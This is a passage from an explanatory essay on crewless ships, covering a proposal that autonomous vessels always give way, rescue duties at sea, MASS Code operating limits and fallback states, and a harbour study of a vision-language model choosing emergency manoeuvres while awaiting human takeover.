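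The advantage is smaller for a loaded tanker. In the invented channel example, a tanker with a crew should risk grounding only if a large oil spill is less bad than 0.31 deaths. Without a crew, leaving the channel causes no expected deaths but still carries a 5 percent chance of a spill, so the threshold rises to 0.018 / 0.05 = 0.36 deaths. The rise is small because the crew's safety was a small part of the calculation.

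A grounded ship also needs a salvage crew, who may have to board a damaged hull in bad weather. A ship that steers itself may still carry technicians or scientists, so its software has to check whether anyone is aboard before treating the ship as expendable.

### Always giving way to crewed ships

In a Maritime Executive article on robot ethics, the marine investigator Captain Terry Ogg proposes that the traffic rules require fully autonomous ships with nobody aboard to always keep clear of crewed ones. Ogg is responding to engineering projects such as MAXCMAS, in which Queen's University Belfast and industry partners set out to make software comply with the current rules, the COLREGs. Ogg asks why anyone would want a machine to do that, and argues that regulators should start from ethics and work towards the rules.

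One of Ogg's reasons is a doubt that a machine should hold any privilege over people, however trivial. The COLREGs favour some vessels over others, including those that can't manoeuvre well, those short of deep water and the stand-on vessel in a crossing. But "privilege" is slightly misleading, because being the stand-on vessel is also a duty, and people who live along the coast also benefit when small boats leave a deep tanker room in a channel.

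The other reason, about human error, is more persuasive. When two crewed ships meet, either crew can make a mistake. Ogg cites the *Ercole* and the *Embiricos*, which collided in the China Seas in 1970 with substantial loss of life, although each crew had known about the other ship from 18 miles away. If one ship is autonomous, only one crew can make a mistake, but that crew may be more likely to make one because the encounter is unfamiliar and they don't know how the machine will behave. Ogg wants the machine to carry the main burden of keeping clear, at least initially, so that the crew's uncertainty matters less.

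This is plausible, but Ogg gives no data on how crews react to autonomous ships. The argument also depends on the software outperforming a bridge team that makes no mistakes, a standard Ogg thinks the industry should demand. The software must also detect a wooden boat before it can give way to it, whatever rule it follows.

In Ogg's scheme, the duty depends on who is steering:

| Situation | Rule Ogg proposes |
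|---|---|
| A person, aboard or ashore, steers the ship and meets a crewed vessel | Ordinary COLREGs |
| Software steers, and nobody is aboard | Gives way to crewed vessels |
| Software steers, and people aboard are doing other work | Gives way to crewed vessels |
| Software steers, and a person is ready to intervene | Gives way to crewed vessels, even if the person takes over during the encounter |
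| Two ships steered by software meet | Ordinary COLREGs, so that crews nearby can predict both ships |

### The cost in predictability

Ogg's rule, unlike the COLREGs, requires a crew to know whether a person or software is steering the other ship. Suppose software is steering the westbound coaster and people are steering the northbound cargo ship. The COLREGs require the cargo ship to keep clear, but Ogg's rule would require the coaster to. If the cargo ship's crew don't realise that the coaster is autonomous, both ships will manoeuvre.

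The next table shows how close the ships come, in nautical miles, if each either holds its course or turns 30 degrees when they are five miles apart.

| Coaster | Cargo ship holds course | Cargo ship turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Holds course | 0 | 1.6 |
| Turns left | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Turns right | 0.8 | 2.5 |

A left turn takes the coaster behind the cargo ship, which is usually how a give-way vessel should pass. But if the cargo ship has also turned, they pass half a mile apart, less than a third of the distance if the coaster had done nothing. A right turn works better here, but it takes the coaster across the other ship's bow, which Rule 15 requires a give-way vessel to avoid where it can. A regulator who adopted the proposal would have to decide how the autonomous ship gives way, as well as when.

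Ogg wants autonomous ships to identify themselves with lights, shapes, radio signals and a synthetic voice. That would help a fully equipped ship, but the skipper of a small wooden boat may have no radio, and would have to see an unfamiliar light and know what it means. The signal would also have to change whenever a remote operator started steering, because the ordinary rules would then apply to the next encounter.

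### Channels, dangerous cargoes and crowded water

A crude oil tanker that draws 21 metres may have no deep water outside its channel, in which case it can't move aside even if a rule requires it to give way. It can slow down, but then it steers less well. If the new rule also cancelled the small boat's duty under Rule 9 not to impede the tanker, more boats would stay in the channel, and the tanker would more often have to choose between hitting one and running aground. Any workable version of Ogg's proposal would keep Rule 9.

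Some cargoes make even a crewless ship dangerous to everyone near it. *Evaluating the Application of International Laws on Navigation and Collision* (Movaghar, 2023) describes how the tanker *Sanchi*, carrying 136,000 tonnes of highly toxic natural-gas condensate, collided with a bulk carrier off Shanghai in January 2018. The tanker exploded, burned for more than a week and sank, and all 32 of its crew died. If the *Sanchi* had been crewless, those deaths would have been avoided, but the explosion would still have endangered the bulk carrier's crew, and the spill would still have spread as far as Japan. Software that may sacrifice its own ship therefore needs to account for the cargo.

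Encounters with several vessels are hard under any rules, because the COLREGs mostly deal with two vessels at a time. If crewed vessels approach an autonomous ship from both sides, the ship must currently keep clear of the one on its right, while the one on its left must keep clear of it. Under Ogg's rule, the ship would have to keep clear of both, but turning away from one may mean turning towards the other. In the middle of a fishing fleet, its only option might be to stop and drift.

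Ogg's rule would also make overtaking odd. Rule 13 requires an overtaking vessel to keep clear of the one it is passing. If Ogg's rule replaced this, a slow autonomous ship would have to dodge a crewed vessel coming up from behind, even though that vessel's crew can see the whole situation ahead and choose which side to pass on.

Skippers of small boats might also learn that autonomous ships always yield, and cut in front of them more often. As an invented example, suppose they now do this 1,000 times a year and one attempt in 10,000 ends in a collision, which makes one collision every ten years. If they cut in ten times as often, there will be one every year, unless the software becomes ten times as reliable. The habit could be even deadlier around other ships. A skipper used to autonomous ships that yield may cut in front of a similar ship controlled by a remote operator who expects the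 skipper to follow the ordinary rules.

These problems are serious enough to reject a general rule that crewless ships give way. But crewless ships can do more than the COLREGs require. They can alter course before any risk of collision exists, when both vessels are free to manoeuvre. They can leave wider margins when they are the give-way vessel, and act as soon as Rule 17 permits when they are the stand-on vessel. Other skippers would not need to know whether a ship was crewless. The owner would pay for the extra time and fuel, which seems fair because the owner has already saved the cost of a crew.

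### What the IMO has decided so far

The IMO has adopted nothing like Ogg's proposal. One objective of its MASS Code is for all ships to coexist safely without impeding each other, whoever or whatever operates them. Movaghar similarly argues in a thesis that autonomous ships have the same navigational rights as other ships, and that the COLREGs should keep their present framework and qualitative wording, with a few crucial amendments. Movaghar considers changing the lookout rule and giving autonomous ships special lights and signals.

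Amendments to the steering rules don't appear to be close. The IMO's navigation sub-committee met in June 2026, and the agenda in InterManager's *IMO Sub-Committee on Navigation, Communication and Search and Rescue, 13th Session* (2026) has no item on amending the COLREGs for autonomous ships. It is one of six sub-committees that will help revise the MASS Code, but in May the safety committee ran out of time to prepare specific requests for them and postponed this until December. According to the IMO's report of the May session, several delegations also thought it unrealistic to bring a mandatory Code into force in 2032 and suggested 2036. The existing rules will therefore probably govern encounters between crewed and crewless ships for years.

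### The duty to rescue

A ship that keeps clear of everybody can still do harm by leaving people to drown. On land, English law generally lets a stranger walk past someone who is drowning, but the law of the sea doesn't let a ship sail past. Article 98 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) obliges each state to require three things of the masters of its ships:

1. They must help anyone they find at sea in danger of being lost.
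2. If they learn that people are in distress, they must go to the rescue with all possible speed, as far as one can reasonably expect it of them.
3. After a collision, they must help the other ship, its crew and its passengers.

Regulation V/33 of SOLAS puts a similar duty directly on the master. A master who is in a position to help and learns from any source that people are in distress must go to them with all speed. Search and rescue services can requisition a particular ship. If the ship can't go, or if going would be unreasonable or unnecessary, the master must record the reason in the log.

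The duty has limits that fit crewless ships badly. Article 98 applies only as far as the master can act without serious danger to "the ship, the crew or the passengers". With nobody aboard, only the danger to the ship matters, so read literally, the article would let a master ashore leave people in the water to save an empty ship from serious damage. The drafters probably protected the ship largely because the people aboard depended on it. If so, the IMO or the flag states could make clear that danger to an empty ship is a much weaker excuse for not attempting a rescue.

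The other limit is that the master must be in a position to help. An owner who builds a ship with no means of lifting people out of the water could argue that it is never able to help. Far from land, a merchant ship may be the only vessel that can reach survivors in time, so rescue becomes less likely each time an owner replaces a crewed ship with one like this.

*The Moral Machine at Sea*, a presentation on maritime law and autonomy, lists the moral limitations of machines in lifesaving under Article 98 as one of three main areas of tension. Those limitations matter less because the duty falls on the master, who is still a person. But a master ashore can't throw a rope to someone in the water, so the practical limitations are harder to overcome.

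### What the MASS Code requires for search and rescue

The IMO's working group finished a draft of the search and rescue chapter in December 2024, according to IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee* (2024). The chapter takes up less than a page in the adopted Code. Under it, the master should comply with the SOLAS duty to help people in distress, and the ship and its remote operations centre should have a ship-specific plan for how the master will do so. The rescue equipment on board should work safely without a crew. Survivors should have a way to talk to the centre and somewhere safe to stay until the ship can deliver them to a place of safety.

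These provisions are sensible, but they leave gaps. The chapter covers whatever rescue equipment is on board but doesn't specify a net, a hoist or a raft. A flag state may also agree to waive a chapter in this part of the Code, depending on how the ship will operate, although the duties in UNCLOS and SOLAS would still apply. Under the rules, the master should be aboard whenever anyone else is. This is already awkward for pilots, and it needs an exception for survivors, since the IMO clearly expects them to be talking to a master ashore.

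Thieves could also climb a ladder meant for survivors, so owners will want to keep it out of reach until the master releases it from shore. A rescue could then fail if the ship loses its connection to shore.

The Code's search and rescue chapter also doesn't help people who go unnoticed. To reduce false alarms, a designer might have the collision-avoidance software ignore objects too small to damage the ship, which could include a person in a lifejacket. The ship would then sail on without anyone having decided to abandon that person. Tests of the software should therefore count missing a person in the water as a failure, even when the ship was at no risk of collision damage.

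### Survivors in the water

Suppose a fishing boat has sunk and its crew of four are in cold water with two-metre waves. A crewless cargo ship reaches them first. Its master can release a climbing net and an inflatable raft from ashore, but nobody is aboard to launch a boat or pull a person up the side.

Going close to survivors is dangerous because the wind pushes a stopped ship faster than it pushes a swimmer. If the difference is 1 knot, a ship that stops 150 metres upwind of them will drift onto them in about five minutes. The ship would shelter them from the waves and bring the net to them, but its rolling hull could crush them or push them under. If it used its engine to stay clear of them, the propeller could kill them. If it stopped downwind instead, it would drift away from them, probably faster than exhausted people can swim.

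The master or the software has at least three options: pass on the survivors' position and leave, stay at a distance and release the raft, or approach with the net. The chances in the next table are invented and depend on how soon a rescue helicopter can arrive.

| Option | Chance that the ship kills each person | Chance that each dies of cold or drowning, helicopter in 90 minutes | Same, helicopter in 20 minutes | Expected deaths, 90 minutes | Expected deaths, 20 minutes |
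|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 50% | 10% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Stay at a distance and release the raft | 0 | 20% | 4% | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Approach with the net | 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.6 | 0.48 |

If the helicopter is 90 minutes away, approaching leads to the fewest expected deaths, even though the ship itself may kill someone. If the helicopter is 20 minutes away, the ship should keep its distance.

Some people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and they might want the ship to keep its distance in both cases. With the helicopter 90 minutes away, approaching leads to 0.4 expected deaths caused by the ship and 0.2 from cold or drowning, compared with 0.8 from cold or drowning if the ship keeps its distance. Keeping its distance is then better if a death the ship causes is more than one and a half times as bad as one it fails to prevent. But this view doesn't support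 leaving, because staying at a distance also kills nobody and saves more people than leaving does.

A master ashore can also ask the survivors in the water, by radio or loudspeaker, whether they want the ship to come closer. If all four say yes, they have agreed to the risk, unlike the crew of the wooden boat in the channel.

There is often time for a person to decide how the ship should respond to a distress call. At 12 knots, a ship takes 50 minutes to reach a vessel ten nautical miles away, which is long enough for the master to take control and consult the rescue services. On the narrow reading of He's principle, this solves the problem, because a person decides which risk to take.

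There is much less time if the ship itself has just hit the boat. A collision is also more likely to kill people if the ship has no crew to pull them out. In the channel example, if each person in the small boat had a 45 percent chance of dying instead of 30 percent, holding course would cause 0.027 expected deaths. A crewless tanker should then leave the channel unless a spill would be worse than 0.54 deaths.

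A ban on every choice that could harm human life gives no guidance in these cases because it rules out every option. The ship can't approach, since its hull could crush someone, and it can't keep its distance or leave, since people may drown. A ban that covered only what the ship actively does would permit it to leave, as Asimov's law would without the clause on inaction. So somebody has to decide beforehand what the ship should do if it finds people in the water and can't reach its master. Otherwise the software will probably keep following its voyage plan, which causes the most expected deaths when the helicopter is 90 minutes away.

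## Operating limits and safe fallback

A ship that finds people in the water and can't reach its master needs instructions written beforehand. The MASS Code contains a general method for writing them, in which the owner defines the conditions in which the ship can operate safely and what it should do when it can't stay within them. Sensible limits can prevent many choices between harms, for example by keeping a tanker out of a narrow channel when there is a strong cross-current. If such a choice arises anyway, the fallback instructions restrict what the software may do.

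### Limits for each system and for the whole ship

The IMO sets limits at two levels. The operational design domain of a single system or function is "the design range in which a system can operate as intended". A camera system's domain might require two miles of visibility and a working lens heater. The operational envelope describes the whole ship's "operational capabilities and limitations". It includes the domains of all the relevant systems, the area where the ship may sail, the traffic it can handle, and the division of work between people and software.

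In an annex, the IMO suggests limits on wind, waves, visibility, water depth, current and radio coverage. One example allows no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles. The owner proposes the number, and the flag state decides whether to accept it.

Under the Code, each autonomous system "should be able to detect whether its current state of operation meets the ODD" (its operational design domain). If one system is outside its domain, the ship may still be within its own envelope, in which case it is in a degraded state but can carry on. For driverless cars, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites a standard under which reaching the border of the domain should trigger either a risk-minimising manoeuvre or a handover to a person. The IMO's second level, the envelope for the whole ship, suits ships because one with good radar can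 often cross open water safely with one camera out of order.

A ship that can't stay within its operating limits should enter a fallback state, a predefined safer condition. The IMO says the ship's response "should avoid harm to human life, other ships, infrastructure, and the marine environment", but doesn't rank these four. It also says that being in a fallback state "should not result in an intolerable risk". If no fallback state works, the ship should activate a contingency plan.

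The owner has to assess the risks of each fallback state beforehand. The IMO wants several independent layers of protection, in proportion to the risk, and wants owners to consider events that disable more than one system. Two fallback states that both need the main engine are not independent, because an engine failure would disable both.

The record attached to a ship's safety certificate has a table of fallback states, listing what triggers each one, how the ship should respond, and the order in which it should try them.

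### Approving the voyage plan

The IMO says that a master's approval of a voyage plan, or of a change to it, should include "verification of its correctness". This means the master should check the depths along the route before accepting the plan.

Software can't ask for approval each time it steers around a boat. The IMO wants it to follow the route "within the predefined limits of allowable deviation". The Code doesn't specify how wide those limits should be, or whether a ship must wait for an answer after alerting the master to a larger deviation.

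The northbound cargo ship has a shoal one mile to its right. If the software could take the ship no more than half a mile off its track, it couldn't make even the 15-degree turn to avoid the coaster, which takes the ship about 0.9 miles off. It could do little except slow down. A limit of two miles would let it steer the ship onto the shoal. It makes more sense to vary the limit along the route, and to have the master approve a corridor of safe water together with the plan.

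### From the first alert to human control

Suppose this cargo ship has nobody aboard and is heading into fog at 12 knots. Its cameras need two miles of visibility, and its operating limits require at least one. These limits and the times below are invented.

| Minute | Event | Status under the MASS Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Visibility falls below two miles. The operator ashore receives an alert, and the ship continues on radar | Degraded state |
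| 4 | Visibility falls below one mile. An alarm sounds, and the ship slows to 5 knots on a heading with deep water ahead | Fallback state |
| 5 | The radar shows a faint, stationary echo one mile ahead | Fallback state |
| 7 | The operator understands the situation and takes control | Human control |
| 30 | The fog has lifted, and the ship returns to its approved plan | Normal operation |

The slower speed gives the operator more time. Ignoring how long it takes to slow down, the ship is about 0.83 miles from the echo when the operator takes control, and would need ten minutes to reach it. At 12 knots, the ship would be 0.6 miles away and would reach the echo in three minutes. A heavy ship loses speed gradually, so the real gain would be smaller. That is a good reason to start slowing at the first alert instead of waiting for the alarm.

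Somebody also has to decide at minute 0 whether the ship may continue on radar alone. Ramidi advises companies to map responsibilities, naming who may authorise operation in a degraded mode. Without such a map, the operator may assume that the software supplier has already judged this safe, while the supplier assumes that the operator will judge it when the situation arises.

The conditions for leaving the fallback state need as much care as those for entering it. If visibility hovers around one mile, a ship with a single threshold at that distance may speed up and slow down every few minutes, and nearby crews won't know what to expect. An owner could require visibility to stay above 1.5 miles for ten minutes before the ship resumes its normal speed.

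The operator might also fail to answer, in which case the ship needs a second instruction, such as heading for a charted waiting area. The IMO wants a ship that loses communications in a security incident to enter a fallback state and be able to stay in it until communications return, so the second instruction may have to work for hours.

### Why stopping is not always safe

A vehicle that stops as a fallback may still be unsafe. The teleoperation paper quotes a definition of a minimal risk condition for cars as a "stable, stopped condition", but adds that a stopped car isn't in a safe state if the remaining risk is higher than people have agreed to accept. *Automated vehicles* (2026) similarly notes that a car may carry out the least risky manoeuvre available and still end up in a dangerous place, such as the middle of a traffic lane. A remote operator then has to decide whether to leave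 it there or move it.

A ship also drifts after it stops. Suppose a tanker 32 metres wide stops moving through the water in the middle of a channel about 244 metres wide, the width of the one at Galveston. A 1.5-knot current straight across the channel would carry it sideways at about 46 metres a minute. Its side would reach the edge of the channel in a little over two minutes, before an operator who needs three minutes could take control.

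A typical cargo ship has one propeller and one rudder, so it can't hold its position against a current the way small craft with several rotating thrusters can. It could drop an anchor, and the IMO wants anchors that people ashore or the software can release during a fallback state. But an anchor needs suitable depth and a seabed that will hold it, and it may damage a pipeline or cable.

A ship that stops in a busy traffic lane risks being hit from behind. Another ship following one mile astern at 12 knots will reach it in five minutes. Rule 10 of the COLREGs also requires vessels to avoid anchoring, as far as practicable, in a traffic separation scheme, which divides opposing traffic into lanes. It may be safer to continue slowly with the traffic until there is room to leave the lane.

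A fallback instruction has to depend on where the ship is. Slowing down may be enough in the open ocean, but in a narrow channel the ship may have to continue, at the lowest speed that lets it steer, until it reaches a wider stretch. In its framework for the concept of operations, the IMO asks owners to define the conditions for fallback across the phases of a voyage.

### How Semantic Lookout chooses a manoeuvre

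Fixed instructions work less well when the danger depends on what something means. For example, a planner that detects a diver's flag on a buoy only as a small obstacle may pass close to it, over the divers. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested a system called Semantic Lookout for such cases. It uses a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text, to choose a short manoeuvre while the ship waits for a human to take over.

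The researchers designed it around a 2024 draft of the MASS Code. That draft required people to be able to override the navigation system "at all times". The corresponding provision of the adopted Code doesn't include those words, but the basic sequence of alert, fallback and human control is the same in both.

After an alert, the system works in five steps:

1. It takes one picture from a camera facing forward, and a separate program marks which parts of the picture are water.
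2. It generates short, straight paths ahead of the boat. It keeps only those that stay on water and at least 40 pixels from anything else.
3. It draws up to 15 of these paths on the picture and numbers them. The number 0 means holding position.
4. The vision-language model receives the picture and a written instruction, which tells it to hold position when uncertain. It returns a short description of the hazard, what the hazard implies, and the number of one path.
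5. The boat follows that path at 1 knot until a person takes over or the alert clears.

If the model fails to answer, gives an invalid answer or has no paths to choose from, the boat holds position and notifies the operator. The software chooses once and doesn't reconsider. Someone ashore can override it with a joystick at any time.

### Results from 40 harbour scenes

The researchers collected 40 scenes from the *milliAmpère*, a five-metre research craft, in a sheltered Norwegian harbour. Ten scenes showed a diver's flag, ten a person in the water, ten a fire, and ten a sign, such as a keep-out notice. The flags and people were real, but the researchers added the fires and signs with an AI image editor.

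They first tested whether ten models, some at several settings, understood the scenes. Another language model compared each answer with a short description written by a person. Half of the awareness score depended on recognising the hazard, a quarter on its implications and a quarter on the proposed action. The last column of the table below shows how far a ship would travel at 12 knots while waiting for the answer.

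| Model | Average response time | Awareness score, out of 1 | Distance at 12 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.7 seconds | 0.830 | 35 metres |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.1 seconds | 0.833 | 45 metres |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 30.0 seconds | 0.866 | 185 metres |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.2 seconds | 0.866 | 365 metres |

GPT-5 at its slowest setting scored hardly better than GPT-4.1, which answered about ten times as fast. But speed alone is a poor guide to a model's score, because Claude Sonnet 4 answered in 4.5 seconds and scored only 0.507. A version of GPT-5 judged the answers. It wasn't shown which model had written each one, but it may still have favoured answers phrased like its own.

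The models did worst where people were most at risk. Christensen and colleagues found that the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers included 64 percent of those about diver's flags and 30 percent of those about people in the water, but only 1 percent of those about fires. Some answers recommended slowing down without identifying the hazard, so an operator might wrongly think that the software had detected the diver. Both difficult categories used real pictures, and both easier ones used edited pictures. The researchers attribute the lower scores mainly to the flags and people in the water being small and rare, though they accept that the edited scenes may have been easier.

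Choosing a specific path was harder than describing the scene. For each scene, at least 11 people marked every path they found acceptable and picked the best one. A path counted as acceptable if at least 60 percent of them accepted it, and up to three paths could count as best. The researchers ran each model three times and used the majority choice.

| Method | Chose an acceptable option | Chose one of the best options |
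|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 68% | 48% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 60% | 40% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% |
| Always take the path furthest to the right | 50% | 13% |

The leading model beat methods that used only the geometry of the scene, but in 13 of the 40 scenes it made a choice the human judges didn't accept. Its margin is also uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence intervals for acceptable choices overlap, at 52 to 80 percent for the model and 35 to 65 percent for always steering right. The model's score is probably too high as well, because it was picked as the best of many settings tested on the same 40 scenes.

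The simple methods were also weak baselines. Christensen and colleagues describe them as stand-ins for real collision-avoidance systems, which combine several sensors. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but confirming that would require repeating the test on real divers' flags.

### The fire scenes and the trial on the water

For the ten fire scenes, the researchers simulated how far each method would move the boat from the flames.

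| Method | Average change after 10 seconds | After 30 seconds | After 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | −0.3 metres | +1.1 metres | +3.5 metres |
| Hold position | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep course | −4.0 metres | −4.3 metres | −4.3 metres |
| Path furthest to the right | −2.6 metres | −2.9 metres | −2.9 metres |

The model's choices increased the distance on average, though at first they brought the boat slightly closer. One scene accounts for 19.5 of the 35 metres gained in total, and without it the average gain after a minute is about 1.7 metres. Large gains were impossible because the boat could travel only about 31 metres in that time. It couldn't turn round and leave because every path pointed forward.

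The researchers then ran the whole sequence five times on the water, with a diver's flag on a blue buoy. The model took about 30 seconds to respond. In the run they describe, the model chose a path down the middle of the channel, away from the flag. All five operators took control by joystick and brought the boat safely to a dock, although three had never driven a boat. The operators found the model's explanations too long to read under pressure and wanted the boat's course drawn on the camera image.

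The trial shows that the parts work together, but it is weak evidence about real emergencies. The researchers raised the alerts by hand and brought each operator to the controls only after the boat had begun its manoeuvre, so the trial doesn't show how quickly someone busy with another ship would respond.

The researchers acknowledge many of these limits. Their tests covered one harbour, with no night scenes, rain or glare, and the system couldn't see hazards outside the camera's view. It also used models over the internet, and the researchers suggest testing smaller ones that could run on board. Onboard models seem essential for a crewless ship, because a lost connection is one of the main reasons to enter a fallback state. Without a connection, Semantic Lookout would hold position, which most cargo ships can't do.

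### Whether choosing from an approved list is still a choice

Semantic Lookout can only choose from an approved list of 15 paths. The broad reading of He's principle still forbids that choice, because any of the paths might take the ship over a swimmer. The narrow reading forbids only discretion over who is harmed, so whether it allows the choice depends on how much the people who approved the list had already decided.

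People approved a method of generating paths that stay on water, but no person looks at the 15 paths before the model chooses one. A swimmer's head may be too small for the program that marks the water to detect. Approving the method also didn't settle which path a ship should take in a particular situation, just as a hospital that approves a list of medicines hasn't decided which one a particular patient should get.

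Suppose a swimmer is to the left and a rowing boat is to the right, and every path passes close to one of them. If the model picks path 4 because of some pattern in its training, it has decided whom to endanger. The list makes harm less likely and probably less severe, since a small craft moving at 1 knot seldom kills anyone, but it still leaves that decision to the model.

A ranking of harms could remove most of the model's discretion. People could program the software to discard any path that passes within a set distance of a person, and to hold position if no path remains. The model would then detect and locate objects, and a fixed rule would choose the path. This would make mistakes easier to investigate. If the boat passed too close to a diver, an investigator could tell whether the model had failed to detect the diver's flag or the rule had set too short a distance.

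Christensen and colleagues compared the model with human judges because these scenes involve conflicting values and have no single correct answer. That is a reasonable way to test a prototype, but people should settle those conflicts before a ship enters service.

### What operating limits cannot do

A limit protects people only if the ship can detect that it has crossed it. This is fairly easy for wind or current, which instruments can measure. It is much harder for software trained on examples to recognise boats, because nobody can fully list the conditions in which it works. As Christensen and colleagues note, its range of competence is implicit in its training data. Traffic limits have a similar weakness, because the ship may miscount the vessels around it. If a ship may sail with up to five vessels within six miles and seven are present, it will count only four if its radar misses three.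 The missed vessels may be the wooden boats that most need protection.

The researchers tested a separate monitor for unfamiliar scenes. It describes each camera picture in a sentence, compares that sentence with descriptions of 1,000 ordinary scenes, and raises an alert if none is similar enough. In the test, it caught all ten artificial anomalies and raised false alarms on about 4 percent of 100 ordinary pictures.

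Ten successes are too few to rely on, because a monitor that missed a quarter of all anomalies would still catch ten out of ten about one time in 18. At one picture a second, a false alarm rate of 4 percent amounts to 144 false alarms an hour, although they would tend to come in bursts because successive pictures look alike. Operators who receive that many will stop taking them seriously.

Other vessels can also create an emergency while a ship is well within its operating limits. In clear weather and light traffic, a speedboat's engine may fail 200 metres ahead of the ship. Because the ship is still within its limits, no fallback state applies, and it has to rely on its ordinary planner and whatever priorities people gave it.

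Operating limits are more useful when they are checked before the ship enters a difficult place. A tanker can wait outside a channel until the current weakens and the fishing boats have left, but if it finds the current too strong when it is halfway through, it has nowhere else to go. At 8 knots, a tanker takes almost 40 minutes to travel a five-mile channel, and conditions need to stay within limits the whole time, so the check at the entrance should use a forecast as well as the present readings.

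Tight limits make a ship less useful. If a ship has separate limits on visibility, wind, current and traffic, and conditions meet each one 90 percent of the time, independently, it can sail only about 66 percent of the time. Its owner will want looser limits or a crew. Tight limits also produce more alerts and fallback manoeuvres, which carry their own risks. For example, slowing down whenever a sixth vessel appears within six miles may create more risk than the extra vessel does.

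### Testing before certification

Before approving a ship, a flag state needs evidence that the limits are set correctly and that the fallback states work. Under the MASS Code, the owner submits a test plan that accounts for high-risk functions, equipment faults, unexpected inputs and fallback states. Before the ship gets its certificate, remote operators should take part in realistic trials, which would show whether the alerts make sense to them.

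Simulations can cover encounters that would be too dangerous to stage. If software avoids a collision in all of 3,000 independent simulated encounters, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that it would collide in fewer than about one in 1,000 encounters like those. That estimate doesn't extend to conditions the simulations left out. For example, if every simulated boat returns a clear radar echo, the result doesn't show how the software would handle wooden boats, which return weaker ones. The encounters should therefore include crews that break the rules, sensors that fail, and boats that appear late.

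The IMO recommends simulations or model tests before trials of the whole ship, but says that simulation-based testing "should not replace full-scale testing". A ship can get a provisional certificate for trials in a specified area for a specified period, with extra safeguards such as a different mode of operation. Testers could use remotely controlled boats and dummies in the water, so that a failure wouldn't kill anyone.

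A test also needs a definition of success. Success is easy to define for an ordinary crossing, where the ship should follow the COLREGs and keep its distance. In an emergency, the ship has to act to minimise the risk of collision, but *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) notes that the COLREGs don't define minimising risk. They also don't describe a state in which a vessel would remain safe indefinitely. The paper's method can therefore prove that software follows certain traffic rules, but can't verify that its emergency manoeuvres minimise risk. Testers could at least check such manoeuvres against a written ranking of harms.

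### Logs and the experience-building phase

After a ship enters service, its logs can reveal problems that the tests missed. The IMO wants every autonomous ship to meet the SOLAS requirements for voyage data recorders, which are similar to aircraft black boxes, and to protect the data during an accident. Before the Code's adoption, *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), a paper whose submitters included Spain and the United Arab Emirates, contained a bracketed proposal to record every degraded state and fallback response, with its time, both on board and ashore. Under the adopted text, the data should instead be detailed enough to restore a complete record of the ship's operations. That probably covers fallback responses, but an explicit requirement would have made records from different ships easier to compare.

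The minimum storage period of 30 days is too short to learn from near misses. A fisherman who had to turn away from a crewless ship may not complain for weeks, and by then the owner may have deleted the data. Owners should keep records of every override, fallback response and close pass for years.

The number of alerts is a poor measure of safety by itself. If one ship has 20 alerts in a month and another has two in the same waters, the second may be better designed, or it may be failing to detect small boats. To find out, investigators could check a sample of the second ship's camera and radar recordings for boats the software missed. They could also replay recorded encounters through a new version of the software before the owner installs it.

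Governments could compare such findings during the experience-building phase. DNV's *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* describes the phase as a time to collect, analyse and share data from projects and operations. Shahbakhsh, in *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, argues that it should be a stress test of the Code instead of a passive reporting exercise. Owners would then have to report cases where a fallback state made things worse. Few will do so willingly if a competitor or a court can use the report against them. The IMO could encourage them by publishing the findings without naming the ships, as long as accident investigators can still get the original records.
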